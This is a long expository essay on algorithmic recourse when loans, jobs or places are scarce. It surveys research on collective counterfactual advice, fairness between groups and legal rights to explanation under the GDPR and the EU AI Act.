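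A fee could make individual choices match the plan. If the clerk's job carried a fee between 1 and 4, Anna would choose bookkeeping and Ben would still choose to be the clerk. Every optimal transport problem has a second form, called the dual, in which the unknowns are prices of this kind. For Anna and Ben, the dual gives the same total of 3.

Ehyaei and colleagues use the dual to describe a market in which financial firms buy loans from banks and sell them to applicants who do not qualify. Applicants buy a loan only if the firm's profit is lower than the effort of qualifying directly. In equilibrium, the two are equal, so an observer could estimate people's effort from prices. The researchers do not propose that applicants pay for the right to follow easier advice. Under such a scheme, Ben in the example would have to pay the fee, although he has the worse alternative.

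They come closest to addressing incentives with an extension that counts people's own gains. A person's gain is the value of the outcome plus any benefit of the change itself, such as having more savings, minus the effort. The adviser then considers only destinations that give every applicant some minimum gain. If the minimum is 1 and either job is worth 4, Anna gains 3 as a clerk and 2 as a bookkeeper, so both jobs are acceptable for her. Ben gains 3 as a clerk but loses 1 as a bookkeeper, so the plan excludes the bookkeeper's job for everyone, including Anna. A lender could instead apply the minimum separately to each person. It could then advise Anna to train as a bookkeeper, which would be better for her than doing nothing but still worse than training as a clerk.

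### Other methods with the same name

Other researchers also compute advice for groups, but most are not trying to prevent crowding. Carrizosa, Ramírez-Ayerbe and Morales (2024), in *Generating collective counterfactual explanations in score-based classification via mathematical optimization*, use the term "collective counterfactual explanations", as Ehyaei and colleagues do, but for a different problem. They find a counterfactual for each member of a group while minimizing the total cost under linking constraints, which are rules that apply to the group as a whole. Without these constraints, the problem would split into a separate calculation for each person.

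Suppose ten rejected borrowers could each qualify by saving more or by reducing their debt. Saving is easier for six of them, and reducing debt is easier for the other four. With separate advice, each borrower would take the easier option. If a linking constraint allows only one feature to change across the whole group, all ten may have to save, and four of them would make more effort than necessary.

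Such a result can be useful to the lender. Carrizosa and colleagues want to identify the features that matter most for getting a whole dataset accepted. Their method can also treat some members of the group individually, so that a few unusual people don't distort the result for everyone else. Under certain assumptions about the classifier, existing software can find the best solution for datasets of moderate size.

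Ehyaei and colleagues object that this approach ignores how many people already have the recommended features, so it may send people toward features that few others have. They add that linking people's advice could make the harm to others worse. That seems right for the ten borrowers if the harm comes from many people saving at once. But the effect depends on the constraint that links the advice, since a rule that no more than five people may receive the same advice would spread people out.

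*GLANCE* (2024) goes further towards shared advice. It looks for a few actions that would get as many people as possible accepted with little effort, and keeps the list short so that it is easier to understand. *Optimal transport group counterfactual explanations* (2026) uses the same mathematics as Ehyaei and colleagues but aims to minimise the group's total effort and give similar people similar advice. It also learns a rule for advising new members of the group.

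| Method | What the joint calculation is for | Likely effect on crowding |
|---|---|---|
| Ehyaei and colleagues | Balancing effort against departures from the accepted population | Spreads people across the accepted region |
| Carrizosa and colleagues | Lowest total effort under rules for the whole group | Depends on the rules |
| *GLANCE* | A few actions that work for many people | Gives many people the same change to make |
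| *Optimal transport group counterfactual explanations* | Lowest total effort, with similar advice for similar people | Can keep similar people together |

A lender that wants to avoid overcrowding therefore has to check what a "collective" method minimises. None of the four objectives includes the number of loans or jobs available, whereas *From Individual to Multi-Agent Algorithmic Recourse* (2025) includes capacity in its objective when it assigns people to several providers with limited places.

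## Choosing who is advised and where they are sent

A bank that knows how many loans it can make could advise only some of the people it rejected and give them a target above the old cut-off. Jabbari treats whom to advise and what score to recommend as a single optimisation problem, and predicts the new cut-off while solving it.

### How a higher target limits the number of followers

In the 1,000-person example, the bank has 100 loans and reallocates all of them after a year. Suppose nobody can raise their score by more than 0.1 in that time, and the bank recommends one target to every rejected person who can reach it. In the table, effort is the total rise in the followers' scores.

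| Target score | Rejected people who can reach it | Total effort | Followers who get a loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 100 | 5.0 | 0 |
| 0.92 | 80 | 4.8 | 20 |
| 0.95 | 50 | 3.75 | 50 |
| 0.98 | 20 | 1.8 | 20 |

A target of 0.95 gets loans for the most new borrowers and takes less total effort than a target of 0.9. Half of the people who could have reached 0.9 cannot reach 0.95, so they do not try. The other half all get loans, though each displaces an existing borrower.

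Jabbari's program looks for the policy that minimises

C − λ · V.

C is the average effort of everyone the bank first rejected, including people who make no effort. V is the share of these people whom the bank accepts after recalculating the cut-off. Failed attempts count in full towards C but do not raise V.

λ sets how much effort one more acceptance is worth. In most of the experiments, each person could spend at most 0.75 units of effort, which for most numerical features means a change of three quarters of a standard deviation in one of them. At λ = 30, the highest value Jabbari tried, one more acceptance justifies 30 units of effort, or 40 people spending everything they can. At λ = 3, it justifies only four people doing so.

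The simplest policy uses a common target, as in the table, so the program sets only one number. With personal targets, it sets a score for each person between the old cut-off and the highest score she can reach, depending on her features. Another version also decides whether to advise her. All applicants eventually face the same cut-off, so anyone whose target is above it works harder than necessary. The extra effort helps only if the cut-off turns out higher than predicted.

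### Predicting the new cut-off

The program improves its policy by gradient descent, so it needs to know how a slight change in the targets would affect the result. With a real cut-off, a slight change usually affects nothing, because a person below the line stays rejected until she crosses it. During training, Jabbari therefore replaces acceptance with a probability,

1 / (1 + e^(−(score − cut-off)/τ)),

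where τ sets how gradually the probability rises. With τ at 0.01, a person who is 0.01 above the cut-off counts as 73% accepted, and one who is 0.05 above it counts as 99% accepted. The smoothed cut-off is the value at which everyone's probabilities add up to the number of places.

This cut-off moves whenever the advice changes. Suppose a small change in the targets would add three expected acceptances if the cut-off stayed still, and raising the cut-off by 0.01 would remove six. The cut-off must then rise by about 0.005 to keep the expected number of acceptances the same. The program calculates this adjustment at each of its 500 training steps, so it accounts for how helping one person lowers the chances of others.

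Jabbari smoothed the cut-off only during training, then evaluated the trained policies with the real cut-off and broke ties by lottery. Too much smoothing can produce worse advice. On one credit dataset, raising the smoothing parameter τ from 0.01 to 0.05 worsened the objective from −8.62 to −6.28, where lower is better.

### What planning for competition achieved

Advice to reach the old cut-off barely helped, but policies that anticipated the new one did much better, especially when people could make larger changes. On ACSIncome, a set of Californian census records, raising the limit on effort from 0.25 to 1.5 increased the share of rejected people who got in from 9.6% to 51.4%. Their average effort rose from 0.05 to 1.11. A common target got about the same share in with an average effort of 0.61.

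On the other datasets, common targets also tended to take less effort for the success they achieved when the success rate was low or moderate. Personal targets achieved the highest success rates but took more effort. At λ = 3, personal targets were higher than the common target for 80% to 100% of the people advised under both policies, and the average effort was close to the limit. A lender would probably also find a common target easier to defend, since two applicants who compared letters would see the same score.

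The number of places still mattered. In an artificial population, increasing the share of applicants the lender could accept from 20% to 60% raised the success rate of rejected people from 7.1% to 26.3%. There were enough places for 25% of rejected people in the first case and all of them in the second, so limits on effort kept most people out even when there were plenty of places.

Jabbari designed the policies on the assumption that everyone follows the advice, then tested what happens when fewer people do. On a German credit dataset, 31.2% of rejected people gained acceptance under full adoption, at an average effort of 0.493. When each person followed the advice with a probability of one half, 20.9% gained acceptance, at an average effort of 0.246. Effort fell by half but acceptances fell by only a third, because those who acted faced less competition. Jabbari's objective still favoured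 full adoption because λ, the weight on acceptances relative to effort, was set at 30. With λ below about 2.4, the same figures would favour half adoption.

The objective leaves out the people the lender initially accepted. In the ACSIncome example, the lender can accept 400 of every 1,000 applicants. If 51.4% of the 600 rejected people get in, they take about 308 of the 400 places, and more than three quarters of the people initially accepted lose theirs. Jabbari acknowledges that these people may lose out and warns against treating a better objective value as a gain for society. A lender that also counted their losses would see little benefit in replacing one group with another, unless the newcomers needed the places more or had become better qualified.

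### Many applicants and many lenders

A person who cannot get a loan from one lender may qualify at another. Khotanlou and colleagues calculate advice for many applicants and lenders together. *From Individual to Multi-Agent Algorithmic Recourse* is an earlier version of the same work.

For every pair of applicant and lender, their program first finds the cheapest change that would satisfy that lender. It converts the cost c of this change into a weight,

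e^(−γ · c),

so that easier changes have higher weights. The constant γ controls how strongly differences in cost affect the weights. The program then looks for the assignment with the highest total weight, in which nobody has more than one lender and no lender has more people than places.

Anna and Ben from the earlier example would each need 1 unit of effort to become a clerk. To become a bookkeeper, Anna would need 2 units and Ben 5. When γ is 1, the clerk's job has a weight of 0.37 for each of them. The bookkeeper's job has a weight of 0.14 for Anna and less than 0.01 for Ben. If both could become clerks, the total weight would be 0.74. If there is only one vacancy for each job, the highest total is 0.50, with Anna as the bookkeeper and Ben as the clerk.

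The difference of about 0.23 is the welfare gap, which measures how far people fall short of the result they would get if every lender had unlimited places. The assignment reaches 68% of that result. If the employer could replace the bookkeeper's job with a second clerk's job, the assignment would reach 100%.

Khotanlou and colleagues tested the method on records of credit-card holders and on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants. For each dataset, they took 200 people whom all 15 simulated providers had rejected and divided 200 places unevenly among the providers. The table shows what share of the ideal result the assignment achieved.

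| Rule for places | Credit cards | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|
| Each provider keeps its places | 0.841 | 0.832 |
| Places can move, with a penalty for each one moved | 0.948 | 0.931 |
| Places can move freely | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The result in the last row follows from the design. There were as many places as people, so once places could move freely, everyone could go to the provider easiest for them. The middle row is more informative because it suggests that moving fewer places can close more than half of the gap. How many should move depends on the size of the penalty, which the researchers chose.

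These figures also do not measure how many people got in or how much effort they made. For Anna and Ben, the same assignment attains 95% of the ideal result when γ is 0.1 and 52% when γ is 3. On the credit-card data, attainment first fell and then recovered as γ increased. The researchers used γ = 100, which is in the range where effort clearly influenced the assignment but second choices still differed from one another.

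### When there are too few places for everyone

If there are fewer places than people, some applicants get no assignment. Khotanlou and colleagues prove that, when places can move between providers, a simple procedure achieves the highest total weight. It finds the easiest provider for each person, then gives the places to the people who would need to make the least effort, so those facing the greatest effort receive nothing.

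The researchers consider this a risk because a system could achieve a high total by serving only the easiest cases. They therefore offer another objective that raises each person's weight to a power between 0 and 1 before adding up the results. Suppose one assignment gives two people weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.6 and 0.3. The first has the higher total, but the second has the higher sum of square roots, 1.32 compared with 1.26.

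On COMPAS, reducing the power from 1 to 0.01 lowered the total weight by 3.4%, while the lowest weight of anyone with a place doubled from about 0.06 to 0.12. With the γ used in this test, the largest effort required of anyone with a place fell by about a quarter. The measure ignores people without a place, so it would miss any harm to someone the program left out. Once the number of people with places is settled, a power close to 0 favours the assignment with the largest product of weights. This gives the worst-off person a weaker form of priority than the researchers describe when they say that such a power puts that person first.

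### Who could assign people to lenders

Khotanlou and colleagues assume that a central planner assigns applicants to lenders and can move places between lenders. They also assume that lenders have no preferences about which applicants they get. The planner would need to know every applicant's features, every lender's classifier and how many places each lender has.

Competing banks are unlikely to meet these conditions. They would have to share their models and budgets and send some applicants to rivals. To move 30 places from one bank to another, the planner would have to move the money for 30 loans. A comparison website might steer applicants towards banks with more money to lend, but it could not change how much each bank lends.

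A planner is more realistic where one organisation already controls several kinds of places. A university could advise applicants across all its programmes and move some places between them, as far as its staff and rooms allow. A bank could do the same for its loan products. A public employment service could coordinate its advice, as the Danish trial suggests, but employers would still control the vacancies. The researchers compare their method with kidney exchange, where coordinated matching already increases the benefit from a limited supply.

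Any planner would also need people to cooperate. Anna may still prefer to train as a clerk, and the assignment gives her no more reason to become a bookkeeper than the collective advice in the previous section did. Khotanlou and colleagues leave the case of self-interested lenders to later work.

### Whether a lender may withhold advice

Rationing advice means telling some people not to try, or telling them nothing, which may spare people wasted effort. Jabbari tested this on an artificial population by starting with a policy that advised only some of the people who could have acted on the advice, then extending it to all of them. Average effort rose from 0.148 to 0.223, but the share who got in rose only from 13.9% to 14.4%. About 95% of the extra effort went into attempts that failed.

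Others think lenders owe advice to everyone they reject. Gupta and Nokhiz (2019), in *Equalizing Recourse across Groups*, hold that justice entitles a rejected person to ask how she could get a better decision next time. Ustun and colleagues' concern with human agency suggests a similar view.

The two sides disagree partly about what a person loses when she gets no advice. If she would certainly fail, she loses only a false hope. But if she could have reached the target, she might have won a place, perhaps from someone the program did advise. Her staying out then also benefits the people who were chosen, so the lender cannot say that it withheld advice only for her own good.

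The lender also decides for applicants how much effort a chance of a loan is worth. Jabbari's objective uses the same λ for everyone, but a woman who urgently needs a loan might gladly save for a year for a 14% chance of getting it. The objective also leaves out the benefits of the change itself, such as her savings.

Lenders may withhold advice for their own benefit, and an applicant who receives none cannot tell whether the lender is protecting her or itself. In *Incentives to Offer Algorithmic Recourse*, Olckers and a co-author (2023) analyse when a decision-maker gains from offering advice. They find that a decision-maker would advise all rejected applicants only in extreme cases, such as when nobody can manipulate the process, and that some applicants may be worse off when a decision-maker is able to offer advice. *To Give or Not to Give?* (2025) describes a similar conflict. Advice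 helps people improve, but it also reveals how the classifier works, and people can share what they learn and use it to game the system.

As a compromise, a lender could give everyone the reasons for their rejection but recommend action only to some. Everyone could then still contest the decision, which is one of the purposes Wachter and colleagues wanted explanations to serve. But a person given a reason as precise as "£3,000 more in savings" knows what to do even if the lender advises against it. Jabbari assumes that people without a recommendation change nothing. If many of them act anyway, the cut-off will rise further than the program predicted, and some of the people it advised will fall short.

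The case for withholding a recommendation is therefore strongest when a person has almost no chance and would gain nothing else from the effort. Even then, the lender would respect her choice better by telling her so in a letter than by staying silent. The case is much weaker when she has a reasonable chance and the lender leaves her out because someone else can reach the target with less effort.

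### Unequal gains for men and women

A program that favours people who can succeed with little effort may also favour one group over another, even if nobody intended this. Jabbari examined this on the Adult census records, using the policy with personal targets and selected recipients. The first row of the table covers rejected people who could reach the old cut-off, and the other two rows cover all rejected people.

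| Outcome | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Share who received a recommendation | 83.9% | 66.7% |
| Increase in the share accepted, in percentage points | 23.1 | 11.4 |
| Average effort | 0.276 | 0.161 |

Men gained about twice as much as women, a wider gap than the difference in recommendations alone would explain. Women may have been less often able to reach the old cut-off, or may have succeeded less often when they received advice.

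Women's average effort was lower partly because fewer of them received advice. Dividing effort by the increase in acceptances suggests that women made about 18% more effort for each extra acceptance. *Does Predictive Fairness Imply Recourse Fairness?* (2026) defines a measure of a disadvantaged group's extra effort, which is zero if that group makes less effort than others. Applied to these averages, it would show no disadvantage for women.

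Jabbari does not include equality between groups in the objective and leaves open what a fair policy would be. *Discrimination Induced by Algorithmic Recourse Objectives* (Perello, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) studies unfairness in recourse more broadly. According to Khotanlou and colleagues, it shows that the usual ways of computing recourse can discriminate even when the classifier is unbiased, because of how recourse costs interact with constraints on the whole population.

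For example, suppose a bank has 50 places for people who follow its advice, and 50 men and 50 women could each qualify. Each man needs 1 unit of effort and each woman needs 1.1. A program that minimises total effort will select all 50 men for advice and none of the women, so a 10% difference in effort excludes every woman. Advising each person separately would have told all 100 how to qualify, although half would then have failed to get a place.

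### Groups that start further behind

Rejected people in one group may also need to make larger changes to be accepted. Bell and colleagues examined this in the two-group simulation described earlier, which started with 1,000 applicants and had 100 places and 100 newcomers in each round. They repeated each setting 100 times. The groups had similar acceptance rates despite their different starting points, so the system would have passed a common fairness test.

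The researchers compared ordinary selection with a rule that fills places separately within each group, in proportion to the group's size. The table shows the results when both groups tended to improve at the same pace. The starting gap is in standard deviations, and the other figures show how much more effort and how many more rounds members of the disadvantaged group needed for each success.

| Starting gap | Extra effort, ordinary selection | Extra effort, separate selection | Extra rounds, ordinary selection | Extra rounds, separate selection |
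|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | 7% | 0.65 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 43% | 13% | 1.18 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 64% | 21% | 1.57 | 0.04 |

The extra rounds matter because they give the cut-off more time to move while a person is still trying. Working harder made up for the delay. When the starting gap was largest, disadvantaged people who tended to improve twice as fast as others succeeded about as quickly as those others, but made 60% more effort for each success.

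In this case, separate selection slightly increased the difference in effort, to 67%. When the groups started level but one worked twice as hard, separate selection raised that group's extra effort from 6% to 37%. This is probably because members of the harder-working group then compete only with one another, so their effort raises their own cut-off. Separate selection also requires a school to turn away some people who score higher than others it admits. Bell and colleagues acknowledge this drawback but do not measure it.

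Bell, Fonseca and colleagues see a person's effort as a possible reason to admit her. *How Much Effort Is Enough?* (2025), a later version of the study, calls this approach effort-aware fairness. In practice, a school would have to know how much effort each applicant had made, and it might mistake a quick rise in a score for hard work.

### Changing the classifier or lowering the cost

Other proposals change the classifier instead of the selection rule. Gupta and Nokhiz measure recourse by a person's distance from the decision boundary, and add a penalty during training if rejected members of one group are further from it on average than those of another. They report that this made recourse more equal and that the classifier still performed well.

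When Bell and colleagues tried this method in their repeated simulation, one experiment went unexpectedly: the classifier's boundary gradually turned around until it gave people an incentive to make their features worse. A method that equalises distances at one moment may therefore fail when a lender uses it repeatedly on people who keep responding.

They also tested a method that adds the advised features to the training data as successes and retrains the classifier. With the largest starting gap and equal effort, it reduced the disadvantaged group's extra effort from 64% to 24%, but the delay grew from 1.57 to 2.48 rounds. The researchers suspect the boundary moved closer to the rejected people, so more of them crossed it and competed for the same 100 places. Combining this method with separate selection reduced the extra effort to 6%.

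*On the Fairness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (von Kügelgen, Karimi and colleagues, 2020) considers subsidies as an alternative to changing the classifier. If members of one group find it harder to gain a qualification, a government could pay part of their costs. This addresses the unequal effort more directly, but where the number of places is fixed, recipients would still compete with everyone else. If the subsidies bring more people up to the cut-off, it will rise for those who do not get one.

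### Advice that separates groups

Advice can require equal effort from two groups and still tell them to change different features. Gao and Lakkaraju (2023), in *On the Impact of Algorithmic Recourse on Social Segregation*, imagine a lender that tells men to raise their credit scores and women to get more education, because each group finds that change easier. If everyone complies, the accepted men and women will have less in common than before. An economic downturn that makes it hard to raise a credit score would then mainly exclude men.

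Gao and Lakkaraju measured this separation with methods from *On the Long-term Impact of Algorithmic Decision Policies* (2019), which adapted measures of segregation between neighbourhoods to people's qualifications. Here, a neighbourhood is a set of people with similar features. Segregation is low if each neighbourhood has the same mix of groups as the whole population.

They began with an artificial population in which the two groups' features partly overlapped, and assumed that everyone followed the advice. Their segregation index rose from 2.90 to 3.23 with the nearest acceptable changes, and to 3.42 with methods that also require realistic features. They prove that both kinds of advice always increase segregation in simple rectangular populations like this one.

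Balanced recourse is a proposed remedy that looks for features common among accepted people of both groups. It reduced the index to 2.35. Three measures of segregation on two real credit datasets gave six comparisons for each method. Each of the four existing methods increased segregation in two to four of these comparisons, although some of the changes were tiny. Neither version of balanced recourse increased segregation in any of the six.

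Balanced advice required roughly two to four times as much effort as advice from the method of Wachter and colleagues, but often no more than advice from methods that look for realistic features. One version failed to find advice for many people in the smaller dataset. Gao and Lakkaraju point out that segregation is not always unfair, since groups may choose to specialise in different qualifications.

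Balanced advice could also make overcrowding worse, because it sends both groups to the region where their accepted members overlap, which may be much smaller than the whole accepted region. In the earlier example, if men raised their credit scores while women gained qualifications, the two groups would not compete for the same courses or be judged on the same few past records. Bringing the groups together reduces one kind of inequality, but Gao and Lakkaraju did not measure how crowded the shared region became.

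## What can be promised to someone who follows the advice

When the bank tells a woman "We would have accepted you if you had £3,000 more in savings", it is describing a decision it has already made. If she is wondering whether to save for a year, she wants to know what the bank will decide next time.

### Report, forecast and promise

The bank can use the same £3,000 to report why it rejected her, to forecast a later decision or to make a promise.

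| What the bank writes | What it amounts to | Effect of many people following the advice |
|---|---|---|
| "With £3,000 more in savings, you would have got the loan this March." | A report | It stays true |
| "With £3,000 more next March, you will probably get the loan." | A forecast | It is less likely to come true |
| "If you have £3,000 more by next March, we will lend to you." | A promise | It costs more to keep |

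The report concerns one person in one round, assuming everyone else stayed the same, and later events cannot make it false. A bank that refused 5,000 people can truthfully send each of them such a report, even if it could never have lent to all 5,000 together. Whether the forecast comes true depends on how many others save, who else applies and whether the bank retrains its classifier. The bank can keep the promise by finding more money or turning someone else away, so the promise depends on what the bank is prepared to do.

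A letter can easily shift from one of these to another. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano (2020), in *The philosophical basis of algorithmic recourse*, suggest telling a rejected person that with certain changes she "would receive a favorable outcome", and giving her a deadline for making them. The first part describes the present model, but the deadline makes it sound like an offer. Fonseca and colleagues warn that advice can harm people by "falsely promising rewards" if it ignores a moving cut-off. Sullivan and Verreault-Julien (2022), in *From Explanation to Recommendation*, propose treating recourse as a recommendation instead of an explanation, which would at least make clear that it is about the future.

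### What the law requires

In the leading European case, a mobile operator in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month phone contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her as not creditworthy. The agency told her it had weighted certain data about her equally, and sent her a score that suggested her credit was very good.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a fully automated decision significantly affects them. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that this is a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step of the calculation would be enough.

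The judgment comes close to endorsing counterfactual explanations. It says the Austrian court could find it sufficient to tell the customer how far a variation in her data "would have led to a different result", but it does not require this method. The press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), is equally tentative, saying that such information "could in particular be appropriate". Both texts refer to the decision already made. According to the judgment, the right exists mainly to let people give their view of a decision and contest it. The ruling does not oblige a company to explain how to succeed next time, or to accept someone who makes the change.

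The ruling does limit what a lender can keep secret. A company that regards the information as a trade secret must show it to a court or supervisory authority, which decides how much the person may see. A bank may therefore withhold a recommendation from people who are unlikely to succeed, but it cannot use secrecy as a reason to give them no explanation at all. The EU may still amend the GDPR. A proposal to do so had not completed the legislative process in July 2026, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026).

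Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right that also covers decisions in which a person relies on an AI system's output. It applies to most of the high-risk uses listed in an annex to the Act, including hiring and access to essential services such as credit. People can demand "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of the main elements of the decision (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*). Article 86 does not mention what they could change. A manual written for the Austrian Ministry of Social Affairs (2025) notes that the article gives companies no detailed instructions on how to comply.

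It is harder to say when a rejected borrower can start using this right. The Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). That summer, an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed parts of Chapter III. The right to explanation is in Chapter IX, according to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, so on paper it has applied since August.

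However, the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are among the postponed parts and do not apply to the listed uses until 2 December 2027. Under the amending law, the Act covers operators of high-risk systems introduced before that date only if the systems' design later changes significantly. A bank could therefore argue that the Act does not yet cover its present scoring system and may not until the system is significantly redesigned. A borrower who relies on Article 86 today may first have to rebut that argument.

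When American lenders refuse credit, they list their reasons in an adverse-action notice. These notices usually give the applicant no target, so the lender cannot use them to promise her anything for reaching one.

None of these rules requires a lender to give any advice, let alone advice that will work. In 2023, Fonseca and colleagues expected laws such as the AI Act to make recourse legally necessary, but the Act's Article 86 requires only an explanation. Even BEUC, a European consumer organisation that campaigned for Article 86, asks in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) for explanations that let people challenge decisions. If lenders owe people advice they can rely on, the reason has to be ethical.

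### Recourse as something owed

Venkatasubramanian and Alfano start from how people plan. Someone may need a loan to buy a car, the car to reach a better-paid job, and the job to support a family, so one refusal can upset the whole plan. They cite a New Jersey study in which 42% of people with suspended driving licences reported losing their jobs, and 45% of those who lost their jobs said they could not find another job.

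Their next premise is that algorithms and bureaucracies now control many of the things people need for their plans, including loans, qualifications and visas. After a refusal, a person can plan again only if she knows what changes would reverse it. She also needs to be able to trust that those changes will still be enough once she has made them, or she has little reason to start.

"The Philosophical Basis of Algorithmic Recourse" concludes that people need a lasting ability to get unfavourable decisions reversed, whatever form those decisions take. It calls this a modally robust good, a term based on the work of the philosopher Philip Pettit. Such a good provides a benefit now and would still provide it if circumstances changed. A friend, for example, would still support you if it became inconvenient. The argument also has a Kantian version, in which human dignity rests on the capacity to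 choose goals and direct one's own life. Recourse protects that capacity by making long-term planning possible.

The premises about planning and institutions are hard to dispute, but the conclusion is doubtful when places are scarce. Any one rejected applicant may have a reliable way to reverse her refusal, but if there are fewer places than applicants, they cannot all have such a way at the same time. An ability that fails when enough other people use it is not robust in Pettit's sense.

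Venkatasubramanian and Alfano recognise part of this problem. They describe a student who learns what grade average a computer science programme requires, spends a year retaking courses, and then finds that higher demand has raised the requirement. They conclude that advice must account for time. Their argument therefore supports giving people dependable advice more than it supports giving advice to as many people as possible. If a lender cannot make its advice dependable, the same concern for people's ability to plan is a reason to tell them that their chances are poor.

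Following unreliable advice can also reduce a person's chances elsewhere. In another of their examples, research universities tell a rejected academic to publish more, while small teaching colleges tell the same person to stop publishing and teach more. An academic who follows one set of advice and still isn't hired is then a weaker candidate for the other jobs.

Critics might object that recourse distracts from making people more secure, so that one refusal would do less damage, and that advice puts another burden on those with the least time and money. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano reply that a society can reduce insecurity and improve recourse together. They add that the wealthy and well connected, who hire lawyers or call in favours, already have recourse, and that they want to distribute it more fairly. This reply has some force even when the number of places is fixed, because telling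 everyone what insiders already know reduces the insiders' advantage.

The people who have to make the effort still bear the burden. For them, Venkatasubramanian and Alfano propose an upper limit on recourse cost. Above that limit, the letter would say that recourse does not seem feasible and would describe the easiest route without recommending it. They worry that a very demanding recommendation implies that people who don't follow it have only themselves to blame. A lender could use similar wording when a change is easy to make but too many people are likely to make it.

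### The case against relying on recourse

Sullivan and Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Explanation Hacking*, would give priority to explanations that help people understand a decision, and they reject the view that explanations people can act on are ethically preferable. They imagine a bank that refuses a loan to a 65-year-old mainly because he is close to retirement. It could truthfully tell him either that he would have got the loan if he had been five to ten years younger, or that he would have got it if he had owed $50,000 less and earned $20,000 more. He can act only on the statement about debt and income, but it hides the main reason for the refusal. The statement about age might give him grounds for a legal challenge.

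Their first criticism is that recourse shifts responsibility onto the person. They give the example of a fire that spreads through a block of flats because the developer broke regulations by using flammable materials. A landlord inspired by recourse would tell the tenants that the fire would not have spread if they had replaced the furniture and books along their walls with fountains, which may be true but ignores the developer's responsibility.

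One can reply that many refusals are sound, and that in those cases it is right to discuss the applicant's finances. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh accept that responsibility sometimes lies with the person. But overcrowding strengthens their charge. Suppose a woman reaches her savings target and the bank refuses her because too many others reached theirs too. If the bank then wrote again asking her to save another £1,000, it would be blaming her savings for a shortage of loans.

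They also object to the assumptions behind the advice. A lender that tells a teacher she would have got the loan as an engineer ignores the cost of retraining, discrimination by employers and the possibility that there are already too many engineers. It may also assume that she can pay off a large debt quickly. If it advises her to cut non-essential spending, it is judging whether her church donations are essential. Lenders can address some of this by offering several options or learning more about each person, but learning more about the teacher won't tell them how many other people are about to become engineers.

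Sullivan and Kasirzadeh's remaining objection, which gives their paper its title, is that one decision can have thousands of true counterfactuals, and a company can search through them until it finds one that suits it. They compare this to p-hacking, in which researchers keep adjusting an analysis until the result looks statistically significant. A company might choose explanations that conceal bias, or give different people explanations that contradict each other. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh want developers to record in advance how their methods will choose explanations, and then follow that record.

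Any method has to choose among counterfactuals, and they concede that their own approach is also open to abuse. That problem matters particularly for advice computed for a whole group. When a program sends Anna to train as a bookkeeper so that Ben can be the clerk, it picks her counterfactual partly for his sake. She could still qualify that way, but it isn't her easiest route, and her lack of bookkeeping training may not be the main reason she was rejected. A letter that presented this counterfactual as the explanation for her rejection would mislead her.

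Sullivan and Kasirzadeh also consider the objection that any true counterfactual improves understanding. They reply that a true counterfactual may concern only a minor influence on the decision, when people need to know the central ones. But they offer no worked-out method for finding the central reasons, and they allow that counterfactual methods may be unsuitable for this. Another objection is that people want advice they can act on. They reply that lenders may give such advice separately, but should call it a recommendation and should still give an explanation aimed at understanding with every decision.

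This leaves less disagreement than the paper's title suggests. A letter could state the main reasons for the refusal and then recommend a change, which should satisfy both sides if the recommendation is dependable. But understanding the classifier doesn't make the recommendation dependable. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh compare understanding to learning the rules of a game rather than being told a single move. When places are limited, an applicant who knows the rules also needs to know how many others are competing and how many can succeed.

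### Guarantees, warnings and who pays for them

A lender can reduce this uncertainty or tell people about it. The measures below differ mainly in who is worse off when more people than expected follow the advice.

| Measure | What a follower can count on | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| An expiry date with no guarantee | Knowing when to stop relying on the advice | Followers |
| A published success rate | An estimate of her chances | Followers who fail |
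| A cut-off held for a set period | Acceptance, if she reaches it in time | The lender, or the people it turns away instead |
| Places reserved for followers | A place, if there are enough for all followers | Other applicants |

With an expiry date, a person who needs a year to save can see whether she has enough time. The date alone does not stop the cut-off from rising next week. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano therefore add a guarantee that anyone who meets the stated criteria before the date would automatically get the benefit, even if the rules for others had changed.

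The proposal draws on two legal principles. In American law, a new law cannot retroactively disadvantage an accused person. In European law, the milder of the old and new rules applies. A lender that adopted the European principle would honour its old advice if its standards rose, and would use the new standards for everyone if they fell. If a retrained classifier required more savings but less income, neither rule would be clearly milder, and the applicant could choose between them.

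When a lender has enough money for everyone who qualifies, this guarantee protects followers against retraining. It costs the lender little if the advice is performatively valid, since the new classifier would accept the followers anyway. If followers repay less often than expected, the lender bears the losses.

A guarantee is much harder to keep when the number of places is fixed. If the bank with 100 loans for 1,000 applicants promised to honour the old cut-off and 100 rejected people reached it, the bank would have to double its lending or take the loans away from all its existing borrowers. A shorter guarantee period makes the promise easier to keep because fewer people can reach the cut-off in time, but it excludes those who need longest to save.

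A guaranteed cut-off could create new problems too. Two people with identical records might get different decisions because only one of them holds an old letter. Some people might also apply before they are ready, expecting a refusal, to lock in today's cut-off.

Reserving places gives the lender more control, because it decides in advance how many to give up. Suppose it sets aside 30 places for followers. If it sends 30 letters, it can guarantee a place to everyone who reaches the target, but it will leave places unused if only a third of the recipients act. At that rate, 90 letters would produce 30 followers on average, but more than 30 about 45% of the time. Sending 65 letters would reduce that risk to about 1%. These figures assume that people decide independently, which they may not do if a recession or a pay rise affects many of them at once.

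Reserving places leaves fewer for other applicants. A newcomer may lose a place to someone who holds a letter, even though she has a higher score and never needed advice. Since the lender chose who received the letters, she could reasonably ask why it did not go by her score instead.

A lender that cannot promise anything can still publish how often its advice has worked. Fonseca and colleagues measure such a rate, recourse reliability, and ask how designers could set better expectations. The rate is easy to publish, but the applicant still bears the risk that the advice will fail. To judge whether the effort is worthwhile, she would also need to know how often similar people who changed nothing succeeded.

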